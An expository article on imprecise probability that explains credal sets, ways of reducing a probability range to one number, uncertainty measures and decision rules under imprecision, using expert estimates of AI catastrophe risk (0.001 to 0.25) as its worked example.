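# Reducing expert probability ranges to one number in decisions about AI risk

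## What a probability range is and how it gets reduced to one number

An imprecise probability assigns an event a range of values instead of a single number. Philosophers and statisticians developed the idea for cases where the evidence is too thin or conflicting to support one figure. In 1854, George Boole doubted that the strength of an expectation can always be expressed as a number, and in 1921, John Maynard Keynes argued that some pairs of probabilities cannot even be ranked. Much of the modern theory comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who worked on it from the 1970s, and Peter Walley, whose 1991 book on statistical reasoning gave it a full mathematical form.

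There is no long run of similar events from which to estimate the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Experts often give a range, and panels of experts disagree by factors of a hundred or more. Yet a cost-benefit calculation or a risk model usually takes only one number. Suppose the range is 0.001 to 0.25, which is similar to the spread in the surveys covered in a later section. Depending on the method used to reduce it, that range becomes 0.25, 0.1255 or about 0.018.

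### Credal sets and what the bounds mean

Classical Bayesian theory represents a person's opinion by one probability distribution, which assigns a number to every outcome. The theory of imprecise probability instead uses the set of all distributions that the person's evidence or judgement leaves open, which Levi calls a *credal set*. Seamus Bradley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), compares this set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and together represent one person's state of mind.

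A person's probability ranges can be represented by a set of probability distributions, and whatever holds in every distribution holds for the person. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of someone who puts the chance of snow in London between 0.1 and 0.4 on New Year's Day and between 0.01 and 0.05 on Midsummer's Day. This person has no exact probability for either event but thinks snow is more likely on New Year's Day, because every distribution in the set gives that day the higher probability.

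The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. The gap between them is the *imprecision*. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen, so a catastrophe probability between 0.001 and 0.25 means a probability between 0.75 and 0.999 of no catastrophe. Imprecision is different from chance. A toss of a coin known to be fair is as unpredictable as a coin toss can be, but its imprecision is zero because every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5.

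Theorists usually also require the set to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. For a yes-or-no question, such a set is an interval, described completely by its lowest and highest probabilities.

Walley uses betting to explain what it means for someone's lower probability to be 0.001 rather than 0.002. Before him, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens. As de Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda point out in *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008), this assumes that the person will take one side or the other at almost any price. Walley dropped that assumption. He defined the lower probability as the highest price at which the person would buy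 the ticket, and the upper probability as the lowest price at which they would sell it. At prices in between, the person may be undecided.

Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, illustrates this with a game-show contestant called Jack, who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros if it is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Suppose Jack knows that the urn holds no black balls and knows nothing else about it. He can safely pay up to 5,000 euros to play, because every ball is worth at least that much, and he can safely sell his unseen prize for anything above 10,000. At 7,000 euros his information does not tell him whether to buy or sell. In the same way, somebody with the bounds 0.001 and 0.25 would buy a ticket that pays 1,000 dollars in a catastrophe for anything under 1 dollar, and would sell it for anything over 250. (Nobody could collect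 on human extinction, so for the worst outcomes the ticket is only a device for making an opinion definite.)

Some combinations of prices are irrational. A person who would pay 0.30 for a ticket on catastrophe and 0.80 for a ticket on no catastrophe would pay 1.10 for a certain return of 1. Walley's theory excludes such sure losses. It also requires each buying price to be at least as high as the person's other prices commit them to paying. Prices that meet both conditions are *coherent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives a theorem that buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability distributions. Describing a probability range by betting prices is therefore largely equivalent to describing it by a set of distributions. Different sets can produce the same prices, but different closed intervals on a yes-or-no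 question always produce different prices.

Miranda gives two reasons why a person's buying and selling prices can differ. The person may have no settled preference, because information is missing or conflicting, or may hold a more precise opinion that introspection or the interviewer's method fails to bring out. Levi thought the first case was the interesting one. Better interviewing can narrow a range that comes from clumsy questioning, but it can't narrow one that exists because the expert hasn't made up her mind.

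### Three things that people call a range

An expert who answers "somewhere between 0.1 and 25 per cent" may mean a range in the theory's sense, which is a set of probabilities for one event with none singled out. But people also use the word "range", and the same pair of figures, for two other things.

One kind of range is a pair of quantiles for an uncertain quantity. An expert might say that some AI capability has a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2029 and a 95 per cent chance of arriving before 2060. This range is over years, and it can come from a single precise probability distribution. Even a wide range of this kind need not involve imprecision in the sense defined above.

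Probability ranges are confusing when the uncertain quantity is itself a chance. Suppose an expert's model of catastrophe has an unknown parameter, the chance that a certain kind of system escapes control with disastrous results, and she spreads her belief about that parameter over values from 0.001 to 0.25. Her probability of catastrophe is then a single number, the mean of that distribution, which depends on the distribution's shape. If she spreads her belief evenly, the mean is 0.1255. If she spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the chance gets the same weight, the mean is 0.249 divided by the natural logarithm of 250, or about 0.045. A reader who sees only the two endpoints can't know which distribution she has in mind, or whether she has one at all.

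The third use of a range is to show the spread of answers across a panel. Each member may hold a definite probability, and the range records their disagreement. For example, five experts might answer 0.001, 0.005, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.25, with none of them undecided. The panel has no collective opinion until someone chooses a rule for combining their answers.

### From a panel to a credal set

The set usually includes every probability between the lowest expert estimate and the highest, a simple rule that relies on substantial assumptions.

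A range that includes every value between the experts' estimates treats values that nobody on the panel holds as possible answers. Levi defended this by arguing that, for someone torn between two distributions, every weighted average of the two looks like a possible resolution of the conflict, and a person who is suspending judgement should not rule any of them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes his reasons for giving averages this special standing as not very clearly spelled out. It also raises the puzzle that two events can be dependent under an average even when both parties agree they are independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, and two experts agree that the failures are independent. One expert gives each failure a probability of 0.1, and so 0.01 for both together; the other gives each 0.5, and so 0.25 for both. The equal-weight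 average gives each failure a probability of 0.3 and both together 0.13, whereas independence would require 0.09. The average therefore implies a correlation that neither expert believes in. This problem doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no question, but it matters for a model that multiplies the probabilities of several steps.

The rule also treats the extremes as outer limits on the right probability, which is doubtful if the experts have different evidence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the right way to combine two reports under various assumptions about how the reports arise. Suppose both experts started from the same prior probability, are well calibrated and have seen independent evidence. The correct combined odds are then the product of the two reported odds, divided by the prior odds. With a prior of 0.5, reports of 0.001 and 0.25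 combine to about 0.0003, which is lower than either report because each expert has found evidence against catastrophe and the evidence adds up. With a prior of 0.01, the same reports combine to about 0.032, which is between them. Whether the right probability lies between the extremes therefore depends on facts about the experts that can't be worked out from their two reports alone.

The rule also discards the number of experts behind each estimate. If 98 of 100 experts say 0.02, one says 0.001 and one says 0.25, the credal set is the same as if the 100 had split evenly between 0.001 and 0.25, because only the lowest and highest estimates determine it. Adding experts can therefore widen the set but never narrow it, although one normally expects more opinions to narrow a range.

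The conversion can still be legitimate. Someone who doesn't know which experts to trust, or how their evidence overlaps, may well want a set that doesn't depend on assumptions about either. But an analyst constructs a panel's interval, whereas a single expert who gives an imprecise probability is trying to report what she thinks.

### Shannon entropy and why it picks an end

The best-known way of choosing one distribution from a credal set uses Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is under a given distribution:

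H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum is over all outcomes x. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest, at 1 bit, when p = 0.5. The *maximum-entropy representative* of a credal set is the member with the highest entropy.

Over the range from 0.001 to 0.25, entropy rises from 0.011 bits at the lower end to 0.545 bits at the midpoint of 0.1255 and 0.811 bits at the upper end. It rises throughout because the slope of the curve at p is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive for every p below one half. The representative is therefore 0.25, where entropy is highest. In general, the representative is one half if the interval contains it, and otherwise the endpoint nearest one half.

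This surprises people who expect a representative to sit somewhere in the middle of the range. Entropy measures how hard a distribution's outcome is to guess, and it doesn't depend on the other distributions in the set. Raising the lower bound from 0.001 to 0.2 therefore leaves the answer at the upper bound, 0.25. When all of a panel's estimates lie below one half, the maximum-entropy representative is the estimate of its most pessimistic member.

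The maximum-entropy choice is not always cautious. If the range for catastrophe ran from 0.6 to 0.95, the rule would select 0.6, the most optimistic figure in the range. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis on making machine-learning predictions trustworthy, describes this choice as the one that leads to the most conservative decisions, but "conservative" here has to mean non-committal about the outcome.

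The number that maximizes entropy can also depend on how one divides the outcomes. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, a range from 0.4 to 0.8 for the probability of catastrophe yields 0.5. If one divides catastrophe into two kinds, with no further information about either, entropy is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the probability of catastrophe is two thirds.

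### The other point summaries

Several rival methods use the middle of the set. The *midpoint* is half the sum of the two bounds, here 0.1255. The *centroid* is the average of all the set's members, weighted equally. For an interval, it equals the midpoint.

The *pignistic probability*, from the Latin for a bet, comes from evidence theory, where the lower and upper bounds are called Belief and Plausibility. In that theory, probability can be assigned to a group of outcomes without being divided among them. The running example assigns 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.75 to no catastrophe, and the remaining 0.249 to the two outcomes together. The pignistic rule divides each group's probability equally among its outcomes, so catastrophe receives 0.001 + 0.249/2 = 0.1255.

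Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, argues for a different principle: go the same fraction of the way up every outcome's interval. If l(x) and u(x) are the bounds for outcome x, the *intersection probability* is

p(x) = l(x) + β(u(x) − l(x)), with β = (1 − Σ l(x)) / Σ(u(x) − l(x))

The fraction β is set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example, the lower bounds are 0.001 and 0.75, which leaves 0.249 to distribute across two intervals that are each 0.249 wide. So β is one half, and the probability of catastrophe is again 0.1255.

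The remaining summaries start from a panel's individual estimates. The *median* is the middle estimate and the *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average. With only two experts, whose estimates are 0.001 and 0.25, both equal 0.1255. The *geometric mean of odds* uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The two experts' odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. Multiplying them gives 1 to 2,997, the square root is about 1 to 54.7, and converting back gives a probability of about 0.018. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this operation as an ordinary average of log-odds, which may be the most natural way to see it.

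| Point summary | What it needs | Value for 0.001 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy representative | the set | 0.25 |
| Midpoint | the two bounds | 0.1255 |
| Centroid | the set | 0.1255 |
| Pignistic probability | the committed masses | 0.1255 |
| Intersection probability | the bounds for each outcome | 0.1255 |
| Median | every estimate | 0.1255 (two experts) |
| Arithmetic mean | every estimate | 0.1255 (two experts) |
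| Geometric mean of odds | every estimate | about 0.018 (two experts) |

For the earlier hypothetical panel of five, the median is 0.02, the arithmetic mean is 0.075, and the geometric mean of odds is again about 0.02. The midpoint and the maximum-entropy representative are unchanged because the ends of the range are the same.

According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean are by far the most studied ways of combining forecasts. For moderate probabilities the choice hardly matters. Tammet and colleagues pool 0.3 and 0.8 and get 0.55 with the arithmetic method and 0.57 with the geometric one. Near zero the results differ much more. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) uses the example of 0.001 and 0.5, for which the geometric method yields about 0.03 and the arithmetic mean is about 0.25. The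 arithmetic mean barely changes when a small probability becomes far smaller, even though the change in odds is large. If the lower expert in the running example moves from 0.001 to 0.00001, that expert's odds fall about a hundredfold, but the arithmetic mean falls only from 0.1255 to 0.125. The geometric mean of odds falls tenfold, to 0.0018, and it would be zero if any expert answered zero, whatever the others answered.

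According to Tammet and colleagues, the arithmetic mean is exactly right when one of the two reports describes the actual case and each is equally likely to be the one that does. This fits two rival models of how AI development goes. The geometric mean is exactly right, for example, when two experts with independent evidence start from even odds and each overstates their log-odds by a factor of two. A sevenfold difference in the estimated risk can therefore depend on a judgement about why the experts disagree.

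The agreement of so many methods on 0.1255 is less significant than it looks, because they all pick the middle of the same interval. Cuzzolin proves that the pignistic and intersection probabilities coincide whenever all the undivided probability sits on groups of a single size, which is always the case with two outcomes because there is only one group. With three outcomes, the methods can give different results. In one of his examples, the bounds are 0.1 to 0.8 for x, 0 to 0.6 for y and 0.2 to 0.6 for z. The midpoints of these intervals add up to 1.15, so they are not a probability distribution. The intersection probabilities are 0.388, 0.247 and 0.365, the pignistic ones are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, and maximum entropy gives one third to each outcome. Cuzzolin describes the pignistic probability as the centre of mass of the credal set. This is true of an average over the set's corners, with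 each corner counted once for every order in which the undivided probability can be assigned to the outcomes. The centre of the whole area is slightly different, at about 0.369, 0.254 and 0.377.

Experiments can partly settle which of these methods works best in practice. Huang built credal sets around the output of a small image classifier with three classes and compared three ways of reducing each set to a single distribution: intersection probability, averaging over the set, and maximum entropy. Intersection probability gave the best calibration, meaning that the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy most closely. This test was possible because an image classifier makes thousands of predictions that researchers can check against the correct labels, but there is no such record for forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

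## Mathematical theory: measuring the uncertainty in a credal set

A point summary replaces a credal set with a single distribution, while an uncertainty measure keeps the set and scores how uncertain it is, usually in bits. An analyst could publish that score next to the point summary, so that a reader who sees a catastrophe probability of 0.25 would know whether it is a settled estimate or the top of a range that starts at 0.001. Whether this works depends on the measure, and the main ones can rank the same two ranges differently.

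Measuring the uncertainty in a credal set is difficult partly because some measures cover only imprecision, while others combine it with chance. Machine-learning researchers, who have done much of the recent work, call uncertainty due to chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, including imprecision, *epistemic*.

### Upper and lower entropy

The *upper entropy* of a credal set is the highest Shannon entropy of any distribution in it, and the *lower entropy* is the lowest. For the range from 0.001 to 0.25, the upper entropy is 0.811 bits and the lower entropy is 0.011. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 includes one half, where entropy peaks, so its upper entropy is 1.000. Its lower entropy is 0.881, the value at both ends. Researchers commonly treat upper entropy as a measure of total uncertainty and lower entropy as a measure of the part due to chance, according to *Quantification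 of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026).

Upper entropy fails to show when a single probability hides a wide range. A precise probability of 0.25 has an entropy of 0.811 bits, exactly the upper entropy of the range from 0.001 to 0.25. George Klir, who founded a research programme on measuring uncertainty outside classical probability, gives a more general example in *ISIPTA '03*, a conference volume edited by Bernard, Seidenfeld and Zaffalon (2003). Applied to a yes-or-no question, his example shows that the ranges 0 to 1, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.49 to 0.51 all have an upper entropy of 1 bit, as does a precise probability of 0.5. Klir calls the measure highly insensitive to changes in evidence, since an expert could go from complete ignorance to near certainty that the chance is one half without changing the score.

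### What Walley proposed

The term "upper entropy" comes from Walley. Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral, in another paper in the volume edited by Bernard and colleagues, recount the argument for this measure from Walley's 1991 book, which they consider perhaps the most compelling one. It uses the logarithmic scoring rule, under which a forecaster reports a distribution Q and pays −log₂ Q(x) when outcome x occurs. A forecaster who is sure of a distribution minimizes her expected payment by reporting it. That minimum is the distribution's entropy, so the entropy is the smallest fee she would accept to take part.

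A forecaster with a credal set has no single expected payment. In Walley's approach, she chooses the report that minimizes the highest expected payment under any distribution in the set. If the range is 0.001 to 0.25 and she reports 0.25, she pays 2 bits if there is a catastrophe and 0.415 bits if there is not. Her expected payment is then 0.417 bits if the right probability is 0.001 and 0.811 bits if it is 0.25. Reporting the midpoint, 0.1255, raises the highest expected payment to 0.894 bits, and reporting 0.001 raises it to 2.49 bits. Walley showed that the best report is always the distribution in the set with the highest entropy, and that the fee she needs equals the upper entropy.

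Upper entropy can therefore be interpreted as a price. Abellán and Moral add that this interpretation does not justify replacing the credal set with its maximum-entropy member. Theorems in a later section address the separate question of whether that member is safe to act on.

Walley also objected to representing ignorance with a single distribution. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) cites him for the point that a uniform distribution cannot distinguish a person who judges all outcomes equally likely from a person who has no idea how likely they are. Upper entropy has the same weakness when used as a score, since both people get the maximum score.

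Researchers working with sets like those Levi and Walley studied developed the other standard measures. In 2000, Abellán and Moral extended an older measure by Ralph Hartley to credal sets. In 2006, Abellán, Klir and Moral divided upper entropy into a part for chance and a part for imprecision. Klir also supplied much of the axiomatic case for upper entropy, beginning with his 1994 work with David Harmanec on evidence theory.

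### The entropy difference and its critics

The 2006 proposal, as Caprio and colleagues set it out, is

upper entropy = lower entropy + (upper entropy − lower entropy)

The left side is the total uncertainty, the lower entropy is the part due to chance, and the bracketed term is the part due to imprecision. The equation is true by arithmetic, so this split is meaningful only if the bracketed term behaves like a measure of imprecision.

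The entropy difference is 0.800 bits for the range from 0.001 to 0.25 but only 0.119 bits for the range from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the second range is wider (0.4 compared with 0.249). This is because the entropy curve is steep near zero and almost flat around one half. Moving the first range to the middle of the scale (0.3755 to 0.6245) leaves its width unchanged but reduces its entropy difference to 0.045 bits.

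Robert Nau, Victor Richmond Jose and Robert Winkler, in *ISIPTA '07*, edited by de Cooman, Vejnarová and Zaffalon (2007), describe how each scoring rule has its own expected-score function. Shannon entropy is the one for the logarithmic rule. With the quadratic rule, which penalizes squared error, the corresponding differences are 0.373 for the first range and 0.08 for the second, so the narrower range still gets the higher score without the logarithm.

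In 2022, Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker published a critical analysis of such measures. According to González-García and colleagues, they objected that the entropy difference is only the remainder of a subtraction, with no axioms to justify it and no clear meaning of its own. For yes-or-no questions, they favoured the gap between upper and lower probability. Hüllermeier and Destercke also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

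I think another complaint about the entropy difference is mistaken in its usual form. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) lists the measure as failing monotonicity, the requirement that a less informative model never gets a lower score. But adding distributions to a set never lowers its highest entropy or raises its lowest, so the difference cannot shrink when a range widens at either end. The two ranges above do not violate monotonicity, because neither contains the other. They show that the measure depends on a range's position as well as its width.

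### The generalised Hartley measure

In 1928, Hartley measured the uncertainty of a bare list of possibilities by the base-2 logarithm of its length, so that two possibilities count as 1 bit and four as 2 bits. The *generalised Hartley measure* applies this idea to the probability that a credal set commits only to groups of outcomes. Write L(A) for the lower probability of event A, and |A| for the number of outcomes in it. Then

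GH = Σ m(A) log₂|A|, where m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A|−|B|) L(B)

The first sum is over all non-empty events A, and the second is over every event B contained in A. The quantity m(A), the *Möbius inverse* of the lower probability, is what remains of A's lower probability after subtracting the amounts already assigned to smaller events inside A.

For a yes-or-no question, the generalised Hartley measure equals the width of the probability range. In the running example, the lower probability is 0.001 for catastrophe, 0.75 for no catastrophe and 1 for the two together, so the pair has m = 1 − 0.001 − 0.75 = 0.249. Single outcomes contribute nothing because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and the pair contributes 0.249 × log₂ 2 = 0.249 bits. The measure is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 bits for the range from 0.3 to 0.7, and zero for a precise probability of 0.25.

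The formula takes more steps with three outcomes. In Cuzzolin's example from the previous section, the lower probabilities are 0.1, 0 and 0.2 for x, y and z, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the pairs xy, xz and yz. Subtracting the lower probabilities of the single outcomes from those of the pairs leaves 0.3 on xy, 0.1 on xz and nothing on yz. The remaining 0.3 is assigned to all three outcomes together and multiplied by log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The total is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.585, about 0.876 bits.

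Like the maximum-entropy representative, the score depends on how the analyst divides the outcomes. If the analyst splits catastrophe into two kinds and knows nothing about their relative likelihood, the running example's score rises from 0.249 to 0.396 bits, although no expert has changed her mind about the chance of catastrophe.

Klir divided upper entropy differently, subtracting the Hartley score and calling the remainder "conflict", his generalisation of Shannon entropy. In the running example, his method attributes 0.249 of the 0.811 bits (31 per cent) to imprecision, while the entropy difference attributes 0.800 bits (99 per cent) to it. González-García and colleagues object to both Klir's remainder and the entropy difference because each is defined by subtraction rather than by an independent principle.

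Klir also suggested reporting the Hartley score together with the interval from lower to upper entropy. The running example has a Hartley score of 0.249 and an entropy interval from 0.011 to 0.811, whereas a precise probability of 0.25 has a score of 0 and an interval from 0.811 to 0.811. This distinguishes the two cases, which have the same upper entropy, but it requires three numbers, while the range itself requires only two.

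### The axioms

Klir's case for upper entropy rests on four requirements for a measure of total uncertainty:

- *Subadditivity*: the score for two questions together is no higher than the sum of their separate scores.
- *Additivity*: the two sides are equal when the questions do not interact.
- *Monotonicity*: removing distributions from a set never raises its score.
- *Range*: the score, in bits, lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

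Upper entropy meets all four requirements, but Abellán and Moral note that Harmanec and Klir, who defended it with axioms in evidence theory, did not prove that it is the only acceptable measure. It has lasted partly because rival measures failed. Researchers tried many times to generalise Shannon entropy directly and add the result to the Hartley score, but Klir reports that every such sum violated subadditivity. He refutes one late candidate, based on an index from game theory, with an example of two yes-or-no questions in which the joint score exceeds the sum of the separate scores by 0.1 bits.

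Later authors use different lists of axioms. Chau and colleagues require a score of zero for any precise distribution, which suits a measure of imprecision and rules out upper entropy. González-García and colleagues require only that the score of a precise distribution depend on that distribution alone, which upper entropy satisfies. They also omit subadditivity and additivity because they focus on single predictions. Saying that a measure "satisfies the axioms" therefore means little without specifying whether the axioms describe total uncertainty or imprecision.

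Subadditivity is a particular problem for measures of imprecision. Suppose an expert is sure that each of two safeguards has a 0.5 chance of failing but has no idea how the failures are related. The chance that both fail could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Neither safeguard's failure probability is imprecise on its own, so a subadditive measure must give the joint set a score of zero, even though that set is plainly imprecise. Andrey Bronevich and Alexander Lepskiy, in the 2007 volume edited by de Cooman and colleagues, state more generally that no measure can be subadditive and also rise whenever the lower probabilities become strictly weaker. They drop subadditivity, which they think concerns a different kind of uncertainty.

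In the same example, the generalised Hartley measure is not subadditive, although Klir says it is, as do Chau and colleagues. Its value is 0.83 bits for the two safeguards together and zero for each one separately. Subadditivity does hold in evidence theory, where every m(A) is non-negative, but in this example some are negative. A risk model that multiplies the probabilities of several steps can easily produce a credal set like this one, because experts often have views about each step but none about how the steps depend on one another.

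### Distances and integral measures

Recent measures are based on the distance between distributions. González-García and colleagues define imprecision as half the largest distance between any two members of the set. For total uncertainty, they measure the distance from certainty of each outcome to the member farthest from it, and take the smallest of these distances. For chance, they report the whole range of values across the members, arguing that choosing a single value would resolve part of the uncertainty that the set represents.

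Their main version uses *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With the range from 0.001 to 0.25, the imprecision is half of 0.249, or 0.1245, and the total is 0.25. Moving a set without changing its shape leaves the imprecision score unchanged but can change the entropy difference.

Chau and colleagues compare upper and lower expectations instead. Their *maximum mean imprecision* is the largest gap between the two over a chosen set of test functions. They compute the expectations with the Choquet integral, a form of integration that works for upper and lower probabilities. If the test functions indicate whether an event happens, the score is the largest gap between the upper and lower probabilities of any event. An analyst who gives a model 90 per cent weight and allows any distribution for the other 10 per cent gets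 a score of 0.1.

| Measure | 0.001 to 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Exactly 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper entropy (bits) | 0.811 | 1.000 | 0.811 |
| Lower entropy (bits) | 0.011 | 0.881 | 0.811 |
| Entropy difference (bits) | 0.800 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Generalised Hartley (bits) | 0.249 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Maximum mean imprecision, for events | 0.249 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Half the largest distance | 0.1245 | 0.200 | 0 |
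| Total uncertainty by distance | 0.250 | 0.700 | 0.250 |

Like upper entropy, the distance-based total doesn't distinguish the range from the precise estimate, since it is 0.25 for both. The three measures of imprecision listed below the entropy difference all equal the width of the range or half of it. This simple relationship doesn't hold in general when there are more outcomes. In Cuzzolin's example, the largest gap for any event is 0.7, while the Hartley score is 0.876.

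Unlike entropy and the Hartley measure, distances can also take account of what the outcomes are. González-García and colleagues mention the Wasserstein distance, under which disagreement about how to divide probability between similar outcomes counts for less than disagreement about how to divide it between very different ones. An expert who cannot decide how to divide 0.1 of probability between a minor accident and a moderate one would get a lower uncertainty score than an expert who cannot decide how to divide it between no harm and extinction.

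Experiments with classifiers support the case against the entropy difference. Researchers typically test an uncertainty measure by discarding the predictions with the highest uncertainty scores and checking whether accuracy improves on the rest. Chau and colleagues built credal sets from ten predictors and found that maximum mean imprecision consistently did better than the entropy difference and almost exactly as well as the Hartley measure. González-García and colleagues used 59 data sets with at most ten classes. The average area under the accuracy curve, out of 100, was 79.5 for the entropy difference, 86.8 for their own imprecision measure and 87.1 for the Hartley measure. Lower entropy, which is not a measure of imprecision, was the best guide to likely errors, with a score of 89.2.

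Abellán and Moral used upper entropy to decide when a classification tree should branch, and compared it with the sum of upper entropy and the Hartley score. On ten data sets, with the simpler of their two methods, upper entropy alone gave higher test accuracy on seven, the same on two and lower on one. This is evidence that upper entropy is a useful measure of total uncertainty, but building a tree doesn't require showing how far experts disagree.

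### Computing the scores

For a yes-or-no question, each of these scores takes one line of arithmetic. A model with 20 scenarios has more than a million possible events, and computing upper entropy then requires a search for the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (Vu, Destercke and Pichon, 2026) studies this problem for credal sets whose lower probabilities are 2-monotone, which is a large class. A lower probability L is *2-monotone* if, for any events A and B, L(A or B) + L(A and B) is at least L(A) + L(B). The class includes the credal sets of evidence theory and those defined by a probability interval for each outcome, but not the set for the two safeguards.

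An earlier procedure by Abellán and Moral finds the event with the highest lower probability per outcome, choosing the largest if events tie. It divides that probability equally among the event's outcomes, removes them, adjusts the remaining lower probabilities and repeats. In the running example, the lower probability per outcome is 0.75 for "no catastrophe", 0.001 for catastrophe and 0.5 for the pair, so "no catastrophe" receives 0.75 and catastrophe receives the remaining 0.25. For the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the pair has the highest value, 0.5, so each outcome receives 0.5. In a three-outcome example from Vu and colleagues, the second and third outcomes together have a lower probability of 0.8, so each receives 0.4. The first receives the remaining 0.2, and the upper entropy is about 1.52 bits.

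The hard step is finding the best event, and Abellán and Moral had concluded that the problem was difficult. Vu and colleagues show that known optimization methods can find the best event without checking every one. The number of optimizations then grows with the square of the number of outcomes in the old procedure, but only linearly in a new one.

Lower entropy is easier to compute because it always occurs at a corner of the set. The Hartley measure is harder because its formula has a term for every event, which is why Caprio and colleagues chose the entropies instead. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler formulas for the special case in which the events that carry probability are nested inside one another. For example, if three scenarios have upper probabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, the Hartley score is (0.4 − 0.1) × 1 + 0.1 × 1.585, or about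 0.46 bits. The largest gap between any event's upper and lower probabilities is the second figure, 0.4.

### Small probabilities and large factors

Every measure of imprecision in the table uses differences, but disagreement about AI risk is often better described by ratios. A panel whose estimates run from 0.0001 to 0.01 disagrees by a factor of 100, yet its range is only 0.0099 wide and its entropy difference is 0.079 bits. A panel whose estimates run from 0.45 to 0.55 disagrees by a factor of only about 1.2, yet its range is 0.1 wide, about ten times as much. Lowering the bottom of the running example's range a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.00001, raises its width only from 0.249 to 0.24999 and its entropy difference only from 0.800 to 0.811 bits.

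Dividing the upper probability by the lower one does reflect this change, since the ratio rises from 250 to 25,000. But the ratio depends on how one words the question. For "no catastrophe", the original running range becomes 0.75 to 0.999, and the ratio is 1.33. Dividing the upper odds by the lower odds gives the same result for either wording. That result is 333 for the running range and 5.4 for the range from 0.3 to 0.7. By this measure, as with the entropy difference, the running range is by far the more uncertain, even though it is narrower. If a single expert answers zero, the odds ratio is infinite.

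## Decision analysis: choosing with the whole range and with one number

A wide range of probabilities matters to a decision only if different values in the range would lead to different choices. Suppose that a catastrophe is a loss of 1, and that a precaution removes the risk completely but is itself a loss of 0.1. Without the precaution, the expected loss equals the probability of catastrophe, p. The precaution is therefore worth taking only if p is above 0.1.

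In the running example, where the range is 0.001 to 0.25, the decision depends on which single number summarises the range. The maximum-entropy representative (0.25) and the midpoint (0.1255) both favour the precaution, while the geometric mean of odds (about 0.018) favours going without it. If the range were 0.12 to 0.25 instead, every summary inside it would favour the precaution, so the choice of method would not affect the decision.

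### Rules that use the whole set

If the probability range is not reduced to one number, the expected loss is 0.1 with the precaution and anywhere from 0.001 to 0.25 without it. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares most of the rules that decision theorists have proposed for choosing when expected losses are ranges.

The *worst-case rule* is to choose the act with the smallest highest expected loss. The highest expected loss is 0.1 with the precaution and 0.25 without it, so the choice under this rule is to take the precaution. The *best-case rule* is to choose the act with the smallest lowest expected loss. That loss is 0.1 with the precaution and 0.001 without it, so the choice is to go without.

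The worst-case rule tends to favour acts whose results depend little on the disputed probability, whether or not those acts are precautions. In the lecture slides *Decision making under severe uncertainty & applications in classification and risk analysis*, Troffaes describes a company that expects demand to rise with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Doing nothing earns 370 (in thousands of pounds) whether or not demand rises. Buying machinery earns 440 if demand rises and 260 if it does not, and using overtime earns 420 or 300. The worst expected profits are 350 for machinery and 360 for overtime, so the rule selects doing nothing. In the AI problem, the rule favours the precaution only because the precaution is certain to work.

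A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives weight α to an act's worst expected loss and 1 − α to its best. Going without the precaution then has a weighted loss of 0.001 + 0.249α, which is more than 0.1 if α is above about 0.40. The weight expresses an attitude to imprecision and not a belief about AI, so two people with the same credal set can use different weights without disagreeing about any fact.

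*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) derives a related rule from axioms. The rule takes a weighted average of the worst case and the expected result at the set's Steiner point, a kind of centre. The weight on the worst case measures the person's aversion to imprecision. For a yes-or-no question the Steiner point is the midpoint of the range, so going without the precaution scores between 0.1255 and 0.25, and the rule selects the precaution at every degree of aversion. On such questions it is the same as Hurwicz's rule with α at one half or more.

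*Minimax regret* means choosing the act whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much an act's expected loss exceeds that of the best act available. The precaution's largest regret is 0.099, when p is 0.001. Going without it has a largest regret of 0.15, when p is 0.25, so the precaution is the minimax-regret choice.

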